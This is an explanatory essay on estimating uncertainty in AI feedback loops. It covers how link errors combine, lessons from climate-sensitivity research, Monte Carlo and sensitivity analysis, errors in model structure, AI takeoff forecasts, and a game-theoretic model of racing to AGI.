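Experiments, company records and surveys give at best a range for the strength of each link. A loop's gain is usually less certain than any of its links because it combines the errors in all of them. The calculation also depends on having drawn the right links, and widening the ranges does not correct for links that are missing or wrong.

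### How errors multiply

Suppose a loop has three links and a median gain of 0.5. Each link's true strength has a 90% chance of lying between half and twice its best estimate. The errors are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The true strength is therefore as likely to be above twice the estimate as below half of it, and no link can change sign.

Multiplying the strengths means adding their logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, each link's 90% range extends ln 2, or 0.69, in either direction. If the errors are independent, one that is too high often offsets one that is too low, so the combined range grows only with the square root of the number of links:

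$$0.69 \times \sqrt{3} = 1.20, \qquad e^{1.20} = 3.32$$

The 90% range for the gain is therefore 0.5 / 3.32 to 0.5 × 3.32, or 0.15 to 1.66.

The same numbers give a 17% chance that the gain exceeds 1. The 90% range of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so one standard deviation is 1.20 / 1.645 = 0.73. A gain of 1 is twice the median, which is 0.69 higher on the logarithmic scale, or 0.95 standard deviations. About 17% of a bell curve lies above that point.

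If the errors move together, they don't cancel: when one link is twice as strong as estimated, so are the other two, and the gain is eight times as high. The range becomes 0.06 to 4. The standard deviation rises to 3 × 0.69 / 1.645 = 1.26, so a gain of 1 is only 0.55 standard deviations above the median, and the gain has a 29% chance of exceeding 1.

| How the three errors are related | 90% range for the gain | Chance that it exceeds 1 |
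| --- | --- | --- |
| Two of them always cancel | 0.25–1 | 5% |
| Independent | 0.15–1.66 | 17% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 0.09–2.7 | 25% |
| All move together | 0.06–4 | 29% |

The median is 0.5 in every row. Errors with a common source can move together, for example if the same optimistic engineers estimate both how much AI helps with writing code and how much it helps with choosing experiments. Errors that come from the scale used to measure capability cancel, because the scale affects the links into and out of capability in opposite directions.

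The average gain can be misleading because a few very high values pull it up. It is 0.65 if the errors are independent and 1.1 if they move together. Reporting only the 1.1 figure would suggest that the feedback sustains itself, although the chance of that is 29%.

### Why equal errors have unequal effects

Feedback gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 amplify a lasting push by factors of 1.25, 2 and 5. If the best estimate of the gain is 0.5, a true gain 0.3 lower reduces the factor by 0.75, while one 0.3 higher increases it by 3. In the three-link example with independent errors, the middle half of the possible gains runs from 0.31 to 0.82, which gives amplification factors from 1.4 to 5.5.

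The formula for amplification, 1/(1 − *g*), does not hold when the gain *g* is above 1. At a gain of 1.5 it gives −2, which would mean that strong feedback reverses the initial push. If a simulation averaged such values with the others, the result would be meaningless and could be falsely reassuring. It is better to report the probability of a gain above 1 separately and give the amplification only for the remaining cases.

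The classic treatment of this skew comes from climate science. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Without feedbacks it would be about 1.2 °C. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) divides this figure by 1 − *f*, where the feedback factor *f* corresponds to the loop gain. With typical values from climate models, *f* has a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The mean gives a central estimate of 3.4 °C. Lowering *f* by one standard deviation gives 2.5 °C, and raising it by one gives 5.5 °C.

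For small errors, the uncertainty in the amplification equals the uncertainty in *f* times the square of the amplification. When feedback triples the warming, an error in *f* therefore produces an error about nine times as large in the amplification. Roe and Baker concluded that better knowledge of the individual feedbacks would do little to narrow the range of climate sensitivity.

In *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?*, Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) accept the amplification but reject that conclusion. They point out that Roe and Baker judged the width of the distribution by the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C. That chance is zero with no uncertainty, rises as uncertainty grows, and eventually falls as the distribution spreads beyond the interval, so it can stay the same while the uncertainty changes a great deal.

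Both sides' arithmetic is right. If the standard deviation of *f* falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of warming between 4.5 and 8 °C stays at about 18%, but the middle half of the distribution narrows from about 3 °C to 1.4 °C. Whether better measurements help therefore depends on whether the user wants a narrower range or wants to rule out a particular danger.

*Another Look at Climate Sensitivity* objects more fundamentally to the linear formula, arguing that with nonlinear feedbacks a small push has a huge effect only near a tipping point. Roe and Armour (2011), in *How sensitive is climate sensitivity?*, tested how much this matters. In the linear model, the 95th percentile of climate sensitivity is 5.2 °C above the median and the 5th percentile only 1.3 °C below it, a ratio of 4. The strongest nonlinearity they derived from published studies lowered the ratio to 2.8. Removing the skew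 would have required a nonlinearity 20 times as strong.

Other kinds of evidence eventually narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. The 1979 range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C persisted for 40 years, according to Carbon Brief's *Why low-end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) then combined knowledge of the feedbacks with the historical record and evidence from the distant past, and arrived at a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C. The range shrank largely because the three kinds of evidence agreed and their errors were mostly independent.

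### How far the climate analogy holds

The same skew appears for AI whenever the gain is positive and uncertain. However, Roe and Baker can disregard feedback factors of 1 or more because they treat them as physically impossible, whereas an AI gain can exceed 1 for a while, and most people want to know about that case. Excluding gains above 1 also changes the rest of the estimate. Hannart and colleagues show that a bell curve with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25 has a mean of 0.67 once the part above 1 is removed.

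The errors also combine differently. Climate feedbacks add up, so the combined error of several tends towards a bell curve, whereas the links within an AI loop multiply, so the distribution of the gain is already skewed before any amplification.

Sherwood and colleagues found that ancient climates gave the strongest evidence against a climate sensitivity above 4.5 °C, because they show how the whole system responded to very different conditions. AI also lacks a comparable record, since it has one short history in which nearly everything rose together. The strength of the links between capability growth, competitive pressure and misuse risk can also change within a year as models improve or companies change their policies.

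### Methods for uncertain numbers

Researchers can calculate the combined uncertainty of three links in a row by hand, but for a system with many loops they use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random strength for each link from its range, calculates the outcome, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a gain above 1 is the estimated chance of self-sustaining feedback.

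*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of attack. For each, the researchers first estimated the risk with little or no AI, using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how much AI changes the numbers in a Delphi study. Language models also provided estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then turned the ranges for the individual steps into a range for the total risk.

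A simulation that draws every number separately treats the errors as independent, so its result will look too certain if the experts all made the same mistake. One remedy is to draw a shared error first, apply it to every number it affects, and then add a separate error for each. Nobody knows the right size for the shared error, so it makes sense to run the simulation with several sizes.

More simulation runs don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the assumption about correlated errors. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises 10,000 runs. With that many, random sampling would change an estimate of 17% by less than one percentage point, while a different assumption about correlated errors could raise it to 29%.

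Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs contribute most to the uncertainty in an estimate. Suppose we know one link to within a factor of 4 and the other two to within a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the gain is uncertain by a factor of 4.5, and the least certain link causes 85% of the variance in the gain's logarithm. Measuring one of the better-known links perfectly would reduce the gain's uncertainty only to a factor of 4.2. Narrowing the least certain link from a factor of 4 to a factor of 2 would reduce it to 2.5.

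The most uncertain link may not be the strongest. In one group of climate models that Roe and Baker cite, clouds account for less than a quarter of the total feedback but 63% of the variance. The largest feedback is the combined effect of water vapour and of how quickly air cools with height. Researchers usually group these two effects because they vary between models in opposite directions, so treating their errors as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty.

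Changing one input at a time is the simplest form of sensitivity analysis, but it can miss the most important result, which is that a loop's gain could exceed 1. If a loop has an estimated gain of 0.3 and each of two links could be twice as strong as estimated, doubling one link raises the gain to 0.6, while doubling both raises it to 1.2. An analyst who tested the links only separately would report that the gain stays well below 1.

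### When the diagram is wrong

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge "vast uncertainty" in both the data and the model behind their calibration of the research loop. Uncertainty in the model is harder to express than uncertainty in the data, because a simulation can vary only the quantities it includes.

Leaving a loop out of the model can change the estimate considerably. On its own, the three-link loop with independent errors has a 17% chance of a gain above 1. If the modeller left out a reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.2, the chance that the total gain exceeds 1 is 26%. If the omitted loop is balancing, with a gain of −0.2, the chance is 12%.

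Harm from incidents can either slow development or intensify rivalry, so even the sign of its effect is uncertain. Weighting the two signs equally in this example gives a 19% chance, almost the same as leaving the loop out. Reporting only that average would hide that the chance is more than twice as high with one sign as with the other.

Errors in estimating delays mainly affect when the amplification is forecast to arrive. With a gain of 0.5 and feedback rounds of half a year, 94% of the amplification has arrived after two years. If each round takes two years, only half has arrived by then. A modeller who got the gain right but the delay wrong would forecast the total amplification correctly but badly misjudge the next two years.

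Some links also have thresholds. A link's strength may be close to zero while AI can do only parts of a job, then rise sharply within one generation of models once AI can do all of it. Repeated trials before that point would agree closely, but the narrow range they gave would be useless for estimating the link's strength after it.

Even without a threshold, the links can strengthen gradually, as Cunningham and colleagues think the research loop has. If a gain of 0.5 grows by 0.1 a year, it reaches 1 in five years. At 0.05 a year it takes ten years, and at 0.2 it takes two and a half. Measuring today's gain perfectly would not narrow this range. Bottlenecks could also stop the gain from ever reaching 1.

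### Rival models, scenarios and past data

Building more than one model is one way to learn how much an estimate depends on model structure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that replacing AI Futures' earlier model of AI research with an improved one moved the median date for fully automated coding 3 to 5 years later. Much of the change came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before it can do all of the coding. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence since the earlier version did.

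Updating a model's inputs can change its estimate as much as changing its structure. The Full Takeoff Model, an earlier model by Tom Davidson, originally predicted AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures, computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson expected, and updating the inputs moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Agreement between models is reassuring only if they rest on different assumptions. Several models that extrapolate the same METR time horizons will agree even if the time horizons are misleading. When models disagree, averaging them can hide the reason. If one model gives a 10% chance of a feedback gain above 1 and another gives 50%, the 30% average matches neither model, and a reader would learn more from the assumption on which the models differ.

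Forecasters can also widen a model's range by judgement. One model's median date for automated coding was late 2030, but Eli Lifland of AI Futures set his own at mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and possible data shortages. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The size of such an adjustment is a guess, but making no adjustment assumes that the model has no errors of this kind.

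Scenarios are useful where even a rough probability would be arbitrary. A researcher might run one simulation in which governments limit training and another in which they subsidise it, and report the two results separately. Epoch AI's website treats a technical assumption in a similar way, repeating the whole Monte Carlo analysis with a more aggressive view of how much computing power it would take to automate all productive tasks. Because the two sets of results are separate, a reader who finds that view implausible can ignore the second.

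Backtesting a model means fitting it to data from before some date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. The test is weak if growth was smooth, since models with very different feedback can fit the same smooth curve, and more informative if the trend changed. For example, a backtest could check whether a model fitted to data up to September 2025 allows for the faster progress that followed at Anthropic, or for OpenAI's pauses in 2026.

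Backtests can also reveal overconfidence. About nine in ten outcomes should fall within a model's 90% ranges. If the ranges actually contain only 60% of outcomes, there is a 5% chance that at least nine of ten independent outcomes will fall within them, so a test of ten forecasts would probably reveal the problem. If they contain 80%, the model would still pass that test 38% of the time. Most AI quantities also rise together, so ten forecasts rarely amount to ten independent tests.

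### Leaving the disputed values open

Some values, such as the harm from a badly controlled AGI, are so disputed that any range would mostly reflect who chose it. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave the values open instead of estimating this harm, and examine which strategy each set of values would favour.

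Their model has two countries. Each chooses either baseline development or accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country then builds AGI first. The inputs are:

- $A$ is the value of AGI to the country that builds it first.
- $B$ is its value to the other country.
- $x$ is the chance that a country at the baseline pace wins against one that accelerates. It is below 0.5.
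- $c$ is the cost to each country if at least one of them accelerates, from misuse, loss of control or conflict.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. With invented values of 100 for $A$, 20 for $B$ and 0.25 for $x$, one country's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Country's choice | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 60 | 40 − *c* |
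| Accelerated | 80 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, the country bears the cost whatever it does, so it gains 20 by accelerating too. If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating still gains 20 but now brings on the cost. The result therefore depends on whether

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

If the cost is below 20, for example 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If the cost is 30, restraint is stable once both countries choose it, but racing is stable too, so the problem is one of trust. A government that accepted the other values would only need to know whether the cost was above 20.

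Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. The added inputs are $p$, the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round, and four interim payoffs from ordinary AI progress: $C$ if both stay at baseline, $D$ if both accelerate, $F$ for accelerating alone and $E$ for staying at baseline while the rival accelerates. If each country commits to one pace for good, restraint is stable when

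$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\big] < C-F$$

If the loss is 10 and each round has a 90% chance of passing without AGI arriving, restraint holds when ordinary progress at the baseline pace yields at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If that chance is 50%, it has to yield at least 10 more. Two governments that agree about the danger could therefore choose differently because they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive.

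Restraint becomes much easier if each country can see what the other does and would respond to acceleration by accelerating permanently. When the interim payoffs are all equal, the condition given by Abraham and colleagues simplifies to

$$c > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B)$$

If each round has a 90% chance of no AGI, the cost has to exceed only 2 for restraint to be possible in the repeated game, compared with 20 for a single choice. A country that breaks the agreement gets a one-round head start, during which AGI probably won't arrive, and then faces the full danger of a race. Cost estimates ranging from 5 to 500 would lead to different conclusions about a single choice, but all of them would allow restraint in the repeated game. Detecting acceleration quickly would therefore matter more in the repeated game than agreeing on the cost.

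Abraham and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion, that restraint requires shared knowledge of the risks and ways to verify what the other country is doing. One of the many limitations they list is the assumption that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If each government chose only once, and one thought the cost was 10 while the other thought it was 30, the first would accelerate whatever the second did, and the second would then accelerate too, so the lower estimate would decide the outcome for both.

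They also assume that one country's acceleration already brings the full cost. If each country that accelerated instead added a cost of 30, a country whose rival had accelerated would gain only 20 by following. It would stay at baseline even without trusting its rival, and the coordination problem would disappear. This assumption affects the result as much as any of the values do, so the model still depends on a structural choice when its numbers are left open.

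The model also omits other factors that directly affect the feedback between incidents and rivalry. Acceleration might cause small accidents, and the public backlash could reduce the advantage of being first. The size of the danger might depend on the size of the prize. The real race also includes private companies and more countries than the model does. The model keeps the probability of AGI constant from round to round, although growing knowledge would probably raise it. Because of these omissions, the model can show what would make restraint possible, but not how likely it is.

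### What a careful estimate should report

An estimate of feedback should include a range, the chance that the gain exceeds 1, and the year and outside inputs to which both apply. For the three-link example, "a median of 0.5, with a 17–29% chance of exceeding 1" is more useful than "about 0.5". The 17% and 29% figures come from different assumptions about correlation, so the estimate should include those assumptions. It should also list the loops it leaves out and indicate whether adding them would probably raise or lower the result.

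Researchers can use each link's contribution to the uncertainty to decide what to measure next. A link that causes most of the variance may still be a poor target if nobody can run the experiment needed to measure it. Studying a less important link could then reduce the uncertainty more per dollar.

Forecasters should also say in advance which observations would change the estimate, and by how much. Suppose a new trial measured one of the three links as precisely as the existing evidence does, with independent error. If the trial found the link 1.5 times as strong as the earlier estimate, the median gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.61, and the chance that the gain exceeds 1 would rise from 17% to 23%. If it found the link weaker by the same factor, the median would fall to 0.41 and the chance to 9%. Publishing both possible revisions before the trial would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome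 result.
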